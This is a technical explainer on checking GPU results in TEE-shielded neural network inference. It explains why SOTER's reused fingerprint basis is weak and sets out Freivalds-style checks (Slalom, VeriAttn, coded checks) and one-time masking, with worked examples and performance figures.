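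TSQP checks the GPU in the same way as SOTER, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026). The method suits TSQP better than SOTER because TSQP, as Mao and colleagues describe it, outsources the linear layers and keeps the non-linear ones in the TEE. The rule for combining stored answers is therefore valid for everything the GPU computes.

Integers also remove the rounding problem, but the coefficients have to be whole numbers small enough for the combined input to fit the format. A signed 8-bit number can't exceed 127. If two stored inputs both have 50 in the same position, coefficients of 1 and 1 give 100, which fits, but 2 and 3 give 250, which doesn't.

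## Why a fixed basis undermines the check

Shen and colleagues argue that SOTER's check works because whoever controls the GPU can't tell a derived test from a real input, and so has to treat both alike. They conclude that a GPU that keeps passing the tests is probably handling the real inputs correctly too.

The conclusion does follow, provided that nobody can tell the two apart. If a GPU got real inputs wrong more often than tests, the pattern of its errors would be a way of distinguishing them. Cryptographers express this with a number, δ, which measures how well the best feasible method can separate tests from real inputs. A δ of 0 means that no method does better than guessing, and a δ of 1 means that some method is always right. If the GPU gets a share q of the tests wrong and a share r of the real inputs, then

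r ≤ q + δ.

Suppose the GPU has passed 299 tests in a row, which gives 95% confidence that q is at most 1%. If δ is 0, r is at most 1% as well, but if δ is 1, the formula only guarantees that r is at most 101%, which is true of any GPU.

SOTER's guarantee therefore requires δ to stay small for as long as the model is in service. Shen and colleagues assume the attacker can observe everything outside the enclave, so the attacker's record of past traffic grows with every request.

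### Ten vectors in thousands of dimensions

The ten stored inputs are a *fixed basis* because the TEE reuses them for every check. Their *span* is the set of all vectors the TEE can make by scaling and adding them. Every derived test lies in that span.

In the earlier worked example, the stored inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) span a plane in three-dimensional space. If the TEE chooses 2 and 3 as coefficients, it gets one point on that plane, and if it chooses 0.71 and −40, it gets another. No choice of coefficients produces a point off the plane, where most of the space lies.

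In a real network, the span is a far smaller part of the space. If an operator has 4,096 inputs, ten vectors span at most ten of its 4,096 input dimensions, or about a quarter of one percent. The second convolution in VGG19 has about 3.2 million inputs, and SOTER would still use ten cornerstones.

Changing the coefficients therefore doesn't produce a fresh test. A fresh test for the smaller operator would need 4,096 new random numbers, while the TEE draws at most ten for a derived test and the stored inputs determine the rest. This is easy to overlook because the TEE can still make so many different tests. If each coefficient and each input number can take 256 values, ten coefficients give about 10²⁴ tests, a tiny fraction of the about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible inputs.

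The numbers inside a trained network are correlated, so real inputs may also vary mostly within a region much smaller than the full 4,096 dimensions. This would help SOTER only if that region coincided with the span of the stored inputs. There is no reason to expect that, because the TEE drew the stored inputs at random before any request arrived.

The span also limits what the tests can reveal about the GPU's work. A linear operator that gives the right outputs for the ten cornerstones also gives the right outputs for every linear combination of them, so a million derived tests of that operator establish no more than the ten stored pairs could.

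### Why cheap answers and fresh tests conflict

A check can still be secure when its tests come from a small range of possibilities. A cipher, for example, can stretch a short key into a long stream of numbers, even though the streams it can produce are a tiny share of all possible streams. It mixes the key in a non-linear way, so that nobody knows a feasible method of detecting the pattern. Scaling and adding don't hide the pattern, because linear patterns are among the easiest for a computer to work with.

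In SOTER, the TEE makes each test input a linear combination of a stored set, so it can compute the expected answer quickly by combining stored answers. This also means that all the tests lie in one small span. Inputs generated with a cipher wouldn't, but the TEE could no longer combine stored answers and would have to run the slow operator for every test.

A larger stored set widens the span, but it stops saving memory and computation before the span covers the whole space. The TEE would need at least 4,096 stored pairs to span all 4,096 dimensions. For an operator with as many outputs as inputs, these pairs would take up about 134 MB at 32 bits per number, twice as much as the weights. Combining all of them would also take twice as many multiplications per test as computing the answer directly.

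Keeping the first two operators inside the TEE doesn't help with this problem, because the span depends only on the tests, not on what the customer knows about the real inputs.

### Reusing a secret

As a general rule in cryptography, secret random material stops protecting anything once it is reused. The standard example is the one-time pad, in which the sender adds a secret random number to each character of a message. If the sender uses the numbers only once, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the content, because the encrypted text fits every message of that length equally well. Using the same numbers for a second message breaks this guarantee. Schneier notes in *Matt Blaze on OTP Radio Stations* that encrypting a one-megabyte file therefore takes one megabyte of key, which neither side may ever use again. In Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, the US National Security Agency describes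 how a Soviet manufacturer produced about 35,000 duplicate pages of pad during the German advance on Moscow, which helped American codebreakers read at least parts of some 3,000 messages.

Modern ciphers can safely use one key for many messages, but only because their designers built them for it and other cryptographers have spent years looking for weaknesses in them. Merely adding or scaling a secret does not make it safe to reuse.

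SOTER's cornerstones are secrets of this simpler kind. They stay inside the TEE, but the TEE uses them to build every test it sends out. A pad only has to protect text up to its own length, whereas SOTER's ten vectors have to supply tests for as long as the device answers requests.

Shen and colleagues recognised this danger for the secret factors that SOTER uses to hide the weights by linear scaling. They require the TEE to replace these factors after at most n² requests for a weight matrix of size n, a limit based on the theory of the Hill cipher, which encrypts text by matrix multiplication. The TEE prepares the new factors when it has spare processor time. They give no such limit for the cornerstones, which the TEE replaces only when it prepares the network again, for example after a failed test. Replacing the cornerstones more often would reduce the saving, since each new set takes ten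 runs of the slow operator.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) shows that an attacker can bypass the integrity checks of SOTER and TSQP, and attributes the weakness to the reuse of secret keying material. TSQP's use of integers doesn't enlarge the span of the fixed fingerprints. The review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues credited TSQP with protecting integrity, but it covered only work published up to the end of 2025.

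A verifier can safely reuse some secrets if it never sends out anything computed from them. According to Chen and colleagues, systems that divide a network between a TEE and a GPU typically check the GPU's results with Freivalds' algorithm, whose secret can stay inside the TEE.

### What 10,000 random changes can show

Shen and colleagues tested the check by randomly changing the weights on the GPU 10,000 times. The check detected every change, 99.9% of them within ten tests, and raised no false alarms.

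If each test catches a change with probability d, all ten miss it with probability (1 − d)¹⁰. Setting this to 0.1% gives a d of about 0.5, so a single test had roughly an even chance of catching a change. The chance would be higher in exact arithmetic, where even one altered weight would nearly always make the answer to a random test wrong. The tolerance for rounding probably explains some of the misses. Others may have happened because the test was run on a different operator from the one with the altered weights.

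An even chance of catching a change in each test also means that some wrong results reach the user before the check stops the GPU. On VGG19, where SOTER runs about seven tests per request, a change would get through a whole request about once in 128 times, if the tests are independent. On a network with a single hand-over per request, half of the changes would get through the first request and an eighth through the first three.

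These are good results for random changes. With no misses in 10,000 trials, we can be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such changes. The absence of false alarms is evidence of completeness.

The soundness error concerns the worst case, while the experiment measured an average over changes that nobody chose with the check in mind. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage to a file only about once in 4 billion times, a lower rate than 10,000 trials could establish, but it offers no protection against Sarmenta's saboteur.

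The experiment also couldn't test whether the fingerprints look like real inputs. A GPU with altered weights applies the same wrong weights to every input, so the results would have been the same even if the TEE had labeled every fingerprint "test". The GPU treated fingerprints and real inputs alike because Shen and colleagues set up the experiment that way. For the check to be secure, a hostile GPU must be forced to treat them alike.

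Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, makes this distinction precise. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund compare two sources of answers that a verifier with limited time might question: an oracle, which is a function fixed before the questioning starts, and a prover, which can base later answers on earlier questions. With a single prover, the verifier can check claims only about problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. With an oracle, it can check claims about every problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions and appears to be far larger than PSPACE.

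The randomly altered GPU is like the oracle, because its faults are set in advance and don't depend on what the verifier asks. The attacker Shen and colleagues describe is like the prover. Babai and colleagues also show how a verifier can get the benefit of an oracle from two provers that can't communicate. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of those questions, chosen at random, and compares the answers. It repeats this many times to make the chance of error small. A TEE with a single GPU can't use this method because it has no second prover.

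### What matching distances can show

Shen and colleagues tested obliviousness separately. They sampled fingerprints at random and measured the straight-line distances between them. The distances between derived fingerprints followed the same bell-shaped distribution as those between ordinary inputs, while the distribution for fixed fingerprints was very different. They concluded that an attacker can't recognise the derived fingerprints.

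The comparison shows that derived tests improve on a fixed list, at least by this measure. But each distance involves only two fingerprints, and the weakness is a property of the whole collection. Any two vectors lie in a common plane through zero, so the distance between them can't show whether thousands of others lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.

Coin tosses give a simpler example of the same problem. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records a third result, heads if the coins match and tails if they differ. Any two of the three results are independent, so checking them in pairs doesn't reveal a problem. But the three together aren't independent, because any two determine the third.

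More statistical tests like this wouldn't establish obliviousness, because each one tries a single method of recognising fingerprints, and obliviousness has to hold against every feasible method. Designers of random number generators for cryptography face the same problem. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) warn in their testing guide for NIST, the US standards institute, that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use. Cryptanalysts still have to study how the generator works and look for ways to predict its output.

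Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, criticizes the guide and a similar Chinese standard more harshly. He argues that the weakest generators easily pass the recommended tests, so a pass creates false confidence. NIST decided in April 2022 to revise the guide. SOTER's comparison of distances is much less thorough than the 15 tests in the NIST guide, and its result can't outweigh what is known about how SOTER makes its fingerprints.

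### Faults the check still catches

SOTER's check remains useful against a GPU with a fixed fault, such as a worn memory chip, a driver bug or a corrupted copy of the weights. Such a fault does not depend on the ten vectors that the TEE drew at random, so it would escape detection only if the GPU's results for all ten happened to match the stored answers. That is very unlikely if the fault's effects are larger than the rounding tolerance.

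Using new coefficients changes the size of the numbers in the test, which can expose a fault that repeating the ten stored inputs unchanged might never trigger. This benefit is modest, and it does not extend to an adaptive adversary.

The check also catches careless tampering. Swapping in a cheaper model, or overwriting some weights to spoil the answers, changes the GPU's responses to both test inputs and real ones unless the tamperer takes steps to avoid it. The random changes in Shen and colleagues' experiment are a reasonable model of this kind of tampering, and the detection rate is good evidence that the check would detect it quickly.

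Brief faults are harder to catch. If an error spoils one real result and the GPU then recovers, the tests before and after it will all come back correct. For permanent faults, SOTER tests more often than necessary. A device maker worried only about permanent faults could run one test every hundred requests. If each test had a 50% chance of catching the fault, the maker would find it after about 200 requests on average.

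## Checks whose secret never leaves the verifier

A verifier can avoid the weakness of SOTER's cornerstones by never revealing its secret or anything it computes from that secret. The best-known check of this kind dates from 1977, when Rūsiņš Freivalds showed that checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing one.

### The Freivalds check

Suppose a GPU multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. To test whether C = AB, the verifier draws a vector s of random numbers and compares Cs with A(Bs), computing Bs first. If C is correct, the two are equal for every s, so any difference means C is wrong.

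The order of multiplication makes the check fast. Computing AB first would repeat the GPU's work, while computing A(Bs) gives the same vector using only matrix-vector products. For n × n matrices, the check takes 3n² multiplications and the full product takes n³. With n = 4,096, that is about 50 million compared with 69 billion, or roughly 1,400 times fewer.

The saving in time can be much smaller than the saving in multiplications. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that, on three types of chip, checking with ten random vectors applied one after another added 3 to 12% to the time of the product for matrices with at least 16,384 rows, compared with about 0.2% expected from the number of multiplications. On small matrices, the check took longer than the product itself. This is probably because a chip multiplying a matrix by a single vector spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.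 Applying all ten vectors at once, as a narrow matrix, avoids much of this delay.

The entries of s have to be random. An older method of catching hardware faults compares fixed sums of rows and columns. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example of a fault this method misses. The correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), and a memory fault swaps its columns, giving (6, 5) and (6, 7). The rows still add up to 11 and 13, and both columns to 12. Adding up the rows is the same as using s = (1, 1). With s = (2, 7), the correct product gives (52, 56) and the swapped one gives (47, 61), so the check catches the fault. It would miss this fault only if the two entries of s were equal.

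### Why a wrong product rarely passes

If the verifier draws each entry of s from a set of numbers S, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the size of S.

Let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero. Call it d, and suppose it is in row j and column k. C passes only if every entry of Ds is zero, including entry j, which equals

d × sₖ + r,

where r is what all the other entries of s contribute. Suppose the verifier draws sₖ last. By then r is a fixed number, and the sum is zero only if sₖ = −r/d. At most one element of S has that value, so the verifier draws it with probability at most 1/|S|.

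Freivalds drew the vector's entries from 0 and 1, which bounds the soundness error by one half. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proves this case in the same way, by fixing every coordinate of the random vector except one. Repeating the check k times with independent vectors reduces the bound to 1/|S|^k. To reach a soundness error of 2^−40, a verifier needs 40 repetitions if it draws from only 0 and 1, but two if it draws from about a million numbers.

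The proof requires a field, which is a number system where you can divide by anything except zero. Verifiers usually use the integers modulo a prime p, which wrap around to 0 on reaching p. The proof also requires C to be independent of s. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) states both conditions when it limits the error bound to a fixed wrong product over a field.

The proof requires no assumptions about how the GPU behaves. It doesn't need obliviousness, because the verifier sends no test inputs that the GPU could treat differently from real ones. The verifier runs a Freivalds check on every result, so it catches a wrong one with probability at least 1 − 1/|S|, however rare errors are.

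### Checking one result with a stored secret

In a neural network, one of the two matrices holds the weights W and the other holds the inputs, one per row. The check saves a lot of work for a large batch of inputs, but none for a single input. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that, for a single input, multiplying the weights by the random vector takes as much work as computing the output.

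Tramèr and Boneh avoided this in Slalom by doing that multiplication in advance, which is possible because a finished model's weights don't change. Before the first request, the TEE draws s, computes Ws and stores both. When the GPU returns an output y for an input x, the TEE computes the dot products y·s and x·(Ws) and accepts y only if they are equal.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the TEE has drawn s = (2, 7). It computes

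Ws = (1 × 2 + 2 × 7, 3 × 2 + 4 × 7) = (16, 34).

For the input x = (5, 6), the correct output is

y = (5 × 1 + 6 × 3, 5 × 2 + 6 × 4) = (23, 34).

The two sides of the check are then

y·s = 23 × 2 + 34 × 7 = 284,

x·(Ws) = 5 × 16 + 6 × 34 = 284.

If the GPU returns (23, 35) instead, the left side becomes 23 × 2 + 35 × 7 = 291, and the TEE rejects the result.

This check takes one multiplication for each number in the input and one for each number in the output. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that is 8,192 multiplications, a tenth as many as it takes to combine ten stored fingerprints. The two stored vectors take up as much memory as one stored fingerprint. Unlike a planted test, the check gives the GPU no extra work.

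The verifier must have the true weights when it computes Ws. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that a commitment, such as a published digest of secret weights, isn't enough, because the verifier can't compute Ws from a digest. The TEE in Slalom always has the model, so it can compute Ws itself.

### Why the verifier can reuse this secret

The TEE uses the same s for every request. Unlike SOTER's reuse of a fixed basis, this doesn't weaken the check, because the GPU receives only the real inputs and neither s nor Ws ever leaves the TEE.

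An outsider can learn about s only from the TEE's decision to accept or reject a result. A correct result passes for every possible s, so accepting it reveals nothing. If the TEE rejects a wrong result, whoever controls the GPU can rule out the secrets that would have let it pass, but these make up at most a fraction 1/|S| of all possible secrets. Over n wrong results, these fractions add up to at most n/|S|, which bounds the chance that at least one of the results passes, even if the GPU's controller takes every earlier rejection into account. Tramèr and Boneh state that using the same secret n times raises the soundness error at most n-fold.

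If S has about 16.8 million elements and the TEE makes a million checks with one stored s, the bound is about 6%, which is too high for most purposes. If the TEE stores two independent secret vectors and applies both to each result, the bound falls to about 1 in 280 million.

Reusing s causes almost none of this increase. A verifier that drew a new s for each of the million checks would also have a soundness error of nearly 6%, because each wrong result has its own chance of passing. Drawing a new s helps only after a wrong result has passed, when the n-fold bound no longer gives any assurance about later results checked with the old s. The new s restores the original bound.

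Merbaum and colleagues list the gradual leakage from Slalom's stored secret as a limitation. A designer has to account for it when choosing the number of repetitions, since the error has to stay small over all the checks the TEE will ever make. Suppose each check has a soundness error of 2^−40, and a network with 50 outsourced layers answers a billion requests. The bound on the chance that the TEE accepts any wrong result over the whole period is then about 4.5%. A third repetition with a million possible values lowers it to about 1 in 23 million.

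*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses the same accounting. It describes an optional check modelled on Slalom's, and each use adds one check's error to the bound for the whole system.

All of this depends on s staying secret. Someone who learned s, for example through a side-channel leak from the TEE, could use it to choose a wrong result, and the proof would no longer apply. After a suspected leak, the TEE can draw a new s with little computation, because computing Ws for a layer takes as many multiplications as running that layer on one input.

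A stored Ws, like stored fingerprints, goes out of date during training. Tramèr and Boneh left this problem open but suggested using very large batches, for which the ordinary Freivalds check saves work without any preparation.

### How Slalom performed

Slalom makes the arithmetic exact by multiplying every weight and input by 256 and rounding to the nearest integer, so a weight of 0.7 becomes 179. It then computes modulo the prime 2^24 − 3. In the networks Tramèr and Boneh tested, every value was small enough not to wrap around.

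The TEE runs two checks on each layer, with entries of s drawn from about a million integers. A single check with entries from a set of 2^40 would have about the same soundness error, but its products could be up to 64 bits long, and the processor's double-precision numbers can represent all integers exactly only up to 53 bits. With the smaller set, the products have at most 43 bits, so the TEE can add about a thousand of them before reducing the sum modulo the prime.

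The tests ran on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor and an Nvidia Titan XP graphics card. Tramèr and Boneh compared Slalom with running the whole network in an SGX enclave on a single thread. They reported 6 to 20 times the throughput:

| Network | Throughput compared with running everything in the TEE |
|---|---|
| VGG16 | up to 20.3 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times |
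| MobileNet, modified | 6.4 times |
| MobileNet, standard | 3.6 times |

The standard MobileNet falls below the reported range. Its designers minimised the arithmetic in each layer, so outsourcing saves less work, while the check still needs at least two multiplications for every input and output value. The modified version drops the non-linear step between some pairs of layers, which lets the TEE check each of these pairs as a single linear operator.

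VGG16 benefited partly because its weights didn't fit in the enclave, while Slalom's stored secrets took up only about 36 MB. But Tramèr and Boneh still got a speed-up of up to 19.5 times for VGG16 when they repeated the comparison on the same processor outside the enclave.

The GPU accounted for at most 10% of the running time, so the enclave had become the bottleneck. The two processors also exchanged over 50 MB for each image run through VGG16, which is practical only if they are in the same machine.

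These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current TEEs make the baseline much stronger and the networks Tramèr and Boneh tested are tiny by today's standards. But the proof doesn't depend on the hardware.

### Why attention is harder

In each attention head of a Transformer, every token has a query vector. The head compares it with the key vectors of that token and all earlier tokens to get scores. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing the results by their total. The head then uses the weights to average the tokens' value vectors.

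Under the older division of labour, which Slalom uses, the GPU computes the scores and sends them to the TEE. The TEE applies softmax and returns the weights, and the GPU computes the averages. The whole table crosses between the two processors twice. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, a table of 16-bit numbers takes up 72 MB per head. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so sending every table in full once moves about 74 GB. On the machine that Chen and colleagues used, where the connection to the GPU carried about 15 GB per second, that would take nearly five seconds.

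Chen and colleagues found that, for the attention step alone, the older way of sharing work between the GPU and the TEE was slower than running everything inside the TEE. In their own system, VeriAttn, presented in June 2026, the GPU also computes the exponentials, so it can go from scores to weighted sums without stopping. The TEE checks the results and does the final division. The GPU still has to send the table of exponentials to the TEE once, but VeriAttn splits the work into blocks so that the TEE can check one block while the GPU computes the next.

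A second difficulty arises when the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which the model stores in a growing KV cache. If the cache no longer fits in the GPU's memory, part of it stays with the TEE, and sending that part to the GPU again for every new token is slow. VeriAttn has the TEE compute some of the attention itself, using the part of the cache it holds. The best split usually sent 40 to 60% of that part to the GPU and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending all of it.

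### Checking floating-point products

The exponentials in attention are floating-point numbers, so the TEE can't use Slalom's exact integer arithmetic to check the products that involve them. For such cases, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) recommends accepting any difference smaller than a set tolerance.

VeriAttn does this with a version of the Freivalds check that Ji and colleagues designed to catch hardware faults on supercomputers. The verifier draws the entries of the secret vector, w, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product would pass with probability zero, because only a negligible share of the infinitely many possible values make the errors cancel.

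With a tolerance ε, the probability depends on the size of the error. Let D again be the difference between the returned product and the correct one. Each entry of Dw is a sum of normally distributed numbers, so it is normally distributed too, and its standard deviation is the length of the corresponding row of D. If σ is the length of the longest row, a wrong product passes with probability at most

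2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. With k independent vectors, the bound is this number to the power k. The following table gives it for one vector and for ten, the number of repetitions in VeriAttn's tests.

| Size of error (σ) | Bound with one vector | Bound with ten vectors |
|---|---|---|
| half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2.2% |
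| twice the tolerance | 38% | 0.007% |
| 10 times the tolerance | 8% | about 1 in 100 billion |
| 100 times the tolerance | 0.8% | about 1 in 10²¹ |

Very small errors usually pass, large ones almost never do, and those in between pass or fail by chance. *Kernel Contracts* likewise divides the detection curve of a check with a tolerance into three regions. A check in a prime field has no such curve, because the bound is the same for an error of 1 as for an error of a million.

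The choice of tolerance therefore determines what the check guarantees. Chen and colleagues run the GPU honestly beforehand, record the differences caused by rounding, and set the tolerance to twice the largest one. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), which applies the same kind of check to hardware benchmarks, uses three times the typical rounding error of the device. In one of its tests, a corrupted product produced a difference of about 0.0020, above the tolerance of 0.0006. The difference for a product computed with 8-bit floating-point numbers also exceeded the tolerance set for high precision, so a strict enough tolerance can reveal a provider that quietly lowers the precision.

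VeriAttn uses this check for the weighted sums. The GPU multiplies the table of exponentials, E, by the matrix of value vectors, V, and returns the result, U. The TEE then tests whether E(Vw) and Uw agree within the tolerance. With 6,000 tokens and value vectors of 128 numbers, the full product takes about 4.6 billion multiplications, while ten repetitions of the check take about 375 million, or 12 times fewer. The measured speed-up was 11.4 times.

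The TEE draws w in advance and keeps using it during generation. It stores the vector Vw and adds one entry for each new token, so it never has to multiply the whole matrix by w again.

### Checking exponentials

The Freivalds check doesn't work for exponentials, which aren't linear. Chen and colleagues use a different property, which is that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If y₁ = e^s₁ and y₂ = e^s₂, then for any whole numbers a₁ and a₂,

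log(y₁^a₁ × y₂^a₂) = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂,

where log is the natural logarithm. The TEE draws secret whole numbers a₁, a₂, … and computes the left side from the exponentials that the GPU returned and the right side from the scores.

Suppose the scores are 1 and 2, and the secret numbers are 3 and 2. The correct exponentials are about 2.718 and 7.389. The left side is log(2.718³ × 7.389²), which is 7, and the right side is 3 × 1 + 2 × 2, also 7. If the GPU returns 7.5 for the second exponential, the left side becomes about 7.03. The TEE rejects the row if the difference between the two sides is larger than rounding could cause.

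The TEE computes only one logarithm for each row of the table, so a prompt of 6,000 tokens takes 6,000 logarithms per head instead of millions of exponentials. It doesn't need the individual scores either. Each score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so the TEE can first add up the keys, weighted by the secret numbers, and then multiply the query by the total. The same test therefore also covers the GPU's computation of the scores.

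If only one exponential in a row is wrong, its error can't cancel, because the secret numbers are never zero. If several are wrong, the probability that their errors cancel exactly is at most 1/N when the TEE draws each secret number from 1 to N. The proof is the same as for the Freivalds check, with one secret number drawn last.

The TEE also multiplies the difference by a random number from a normal distribution before comparing it with the tolerance. This adds a second term to the bound, of the same form as the one for matrix products. The multiplication seems unnecessary, since the TEE could directly reject any difference outside the tolerance.

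### How strong VeriAttn's guarantee is

Chen and colleagues give VeriAttn's soundness error as two formulas instead of one number because it depends on the size of the error, the tolerance and the number of repetitions. They count any result within the tolerance as normal rounding. For the exponentials, this includes errors that nearly cancel and so keep the weighted total within the tolerance. The formula for exponentials therefore gives a weaker guarantee than Slalom's bound, which applies to every wrong result.

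Their proof for the exponentials also assumes that the GPU fixes its answer before the TEE draws the secret numbers. In the actual design, the TEE draws them in advance and keeps them hidden. The order doesn't matter for a single check, because the GPU's answer can't depend on numbers only the TEE knows. If the TEE reuses the numbers, the bound has to grow with the number of uses, as it does for Slalom.

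Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn's checks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They altered randomly chosen entries in the GPU's results by 1% of their value, or by 0.01 for entries smaller than 1. VeriAttn caught every change in 1,000 such trials for each check and raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials. The miss rate for changes of this type is therefore below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. As with SOTER's 10,000 random changes, nobody chose the errors to evade the checks, but for VeriAttn a proof covers part of what the experiment leaves open.

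In honest runs on four models, VeriAttn and ordinary inference gave the same most likely next token at every position across 100 generated tokens. This shows that normal rounding was harmless in these runs, but other deviations within the tolerance might not be.

The speed tests used the same four models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on a cloud server with Intel TDX and an H20 GPU, handling one request at a time.

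| VeriAttn's speed compared with | First token, after a 6,000-token prompt | Later tokens, in a 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| the older division | 2.60 to 3.38 times | 3.86 to 5.42 times |
| running everything in the TEE | 3.14 to 5.19 times | 2.21 to 3.15 times |

The second column shows that for long answers, the older division was slower than not using the GPU at all. However, Chen and colleagues limited the GPU's share of the KV cache to 2,000 tokens in this test. By a rough count, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model needs 1.3 GB for a cache of 10,000 tokens, and the GPU had 96 GB. The limit reasonably approximates a server with many users, but with a single user VeriAttn's advantage in generation would probably be smaller. The prompt results don't depend on this limit.

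### Doing without a stored secret

In September 2026, Merbaum and colleagues described a version of the Freivalds check for a client who has no TEE and wants to use an open model on someone else's server. The client draws a new random vector after each result arrives, so there is no long-lived secret to protect.

To make the check fast for a single input, the verifier uses a random vector in which nearly every entry is zero, so multiplying the weights by it involves only a few rows or columns. On its own, this would be a poor check because it would miss any error in a position where the vector has a zero.

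They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which lengthens a vector so that even a single error changes a large share of the entries. Their code makes vectors eight times as long and aims to spread every error over at least half of the positions. A random vector with 31 non-zero entries then misses all the affected positions with a probability of at most about 1 in 2 billion. If it hits some of them, the errors can still cancel, also with a probability of about 1 in 2 billion. Two repetitions bring the soundness error well below 2^−40.

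Applying the code to the weights is the slow part, but it involves no secrets, so one party can do it once and publish the encoded weights for every client to use and check. For a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, this took between two and two and a half minutes on one processor thread. The client then checked a result in about 4 milliseconds, compared with 135 milliseconds to compute it. With 1,024 rows, checking took as long as computing.

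The main disadvantage is storage. The encoded matrix has eight times as many numbers as the original, so encoding the larger matrix takes about 8.6 GB at 32 bits per number. Slalom's two stored vectors for the same matrix would take about 130 kB, but the client has to trust the TEE to keep them secret.

Merbaum and colleagues also showed that exact arithmetic is practical for large language models. They rounded weights to 8-bit integers and worked modulo a 31-bit prime. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4. When the server did the matrix products, a laptop without a separate graphics card generated 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, which it couldn't run on its own.

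In this design, the client computes attention itself, so it can round the numbers to integers again before each matrix product and never has to check an exponential. But the client's work then grows with the length of the conversation, whereas VeriAttn moves the attention step to the GPU.

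## Hiding the test with masks or encryption

The Freivalds check sends no test inputs, so there are none to recognise. Alternatively, a verifier can keep planting tests but disguise them so that nobody can tell them from real inputs. Statistical comparisons like SOTER's can't establish that the tests are indistinguishable, so the verifier needs a disguise that has been proven to hide them.

*Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) starts from a simple case in which a verifier wants F(x) for an input x drawn from a known distribution. Beforehand, the verifier draws another input r from the same distribution and computes F(r) itself. It then sends x and r to the worker in random order, and accepts the answer for x if the answer for r is correct.

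To get a wrong result accepted, the worker has to answer x wrongly and r correctly. But x and r come from the same distribution and arrive in random order, so the worker is equally likely to get only x wrong or only r wrong. These two outcomes can't both happen, so each has a probability of at most one half, even if the worker has unlimited computing power.

The proof fails if the worker knows x, or if x looks different from anything the verifier would draw at random. A user's photo or prompt looks different, so the verifier has to disguise it first.

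### The one-time mask

Slalom has a second mode that hides the user's data from the GPU as well as checking the results. For each linear layer f, Tramèr and Boneh have the TEE do the following:

1. Before any request arrives, it draws a vector r of random numbers between 0 and p − 1, where p is the prime that Slalom computes with. It computes f(r) and stores it.
2. When an input x arrives, it sends the GPU x + r, reduced modulo p.
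3. The GPU returns f(x + r), which equals f(x) + f(r) because f is linear.
4. The TEE subtracts the stored f(r) to get f(x), and never uses r again.

Suppose the matrix again has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the input x is (5, 6), and p is 101 to keep the numbers small. If the TEE draws r = (98, 40), then f(r) is (218, 356), or (16, 53) modulo 101. The TEE computes x + r = (103, 46), or (2, 46) modulo 101, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the matrix and returns (140, 188), or (39, 87) modulo 101. The TEE subtracts (16, 53) to get the correct output, (23, 34).

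The GPU receives only (2, 46), which could have come from any input. If x had been (7, 7), for example, the mask (96, 39) would have produced the same message. For every possible input, exactly one mask produces (2, 46), and the TEE draws each mask with the same probability, 1 in 101², so the message is equally likely whatever the input was.

This works only if the TEE draws r uniformly from the whole range. If it drew r from 0 to 9, a 46 in the message would reveal that the input was between 37 and 46. The TEE also has to draw a new mask for each input. If two inputs shared a mask, the difference between the messages would equal the difference between the inputs.

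In practice, the TEE uses a cryptographic random number generator to expand a short secret seed into masks. The proof also requires that nobody can feasibly distinguish the generator's output from true randomness.

A mask on its own doesn't check anything, so Slalom still runs the Freivalds check on the result. But masks would also make tests unrecognisable. An unused r could serve as a test, because f(r) is already stored and the GPU can't tell r from a masked input. With one such test per real input, the chance of accepting a wrong result is at most one half, by Chung and colleagues' argument. With Slalom's two Freivalds checks, the chance is about 2^−40 and the GPU does no extra work, so a system with masks has little reason to plant tests.

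### What the masks cost

Computing f(r) takes as much arithmetic as running the layer on a real input, and the TEE has to do it for every mask. Masking therefore moves the slow part to times when the TEE is idle, without reducing the TEE's total work. Tramèr and Boneh recommend this when requests arrive irregularly but need fast answers. The TEE could prepare masks faster by combining a few stored ones, but then all the masks would lie in the span of a fixed basis.

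The TEE can recreate r from the seed, but it has to store f(r). The linear layers of VGG16 output about 13.6 million numbers per image, so at 32 bits each, the stored values take about 54 MB per image, or 54 GB for a thousand images. Slalom encrypts these values and keeps them in ordinary memory or on a fast disk.

Loading these values and applying the masks also takes time. Adding masks to the integrity checks reduced Slalom's speed-up from 20.3 to 10.7 times for VGG16 and from 6.4 to 4.1 times for the modified MobileNet. These figures exclude the time spent preparing the masks.
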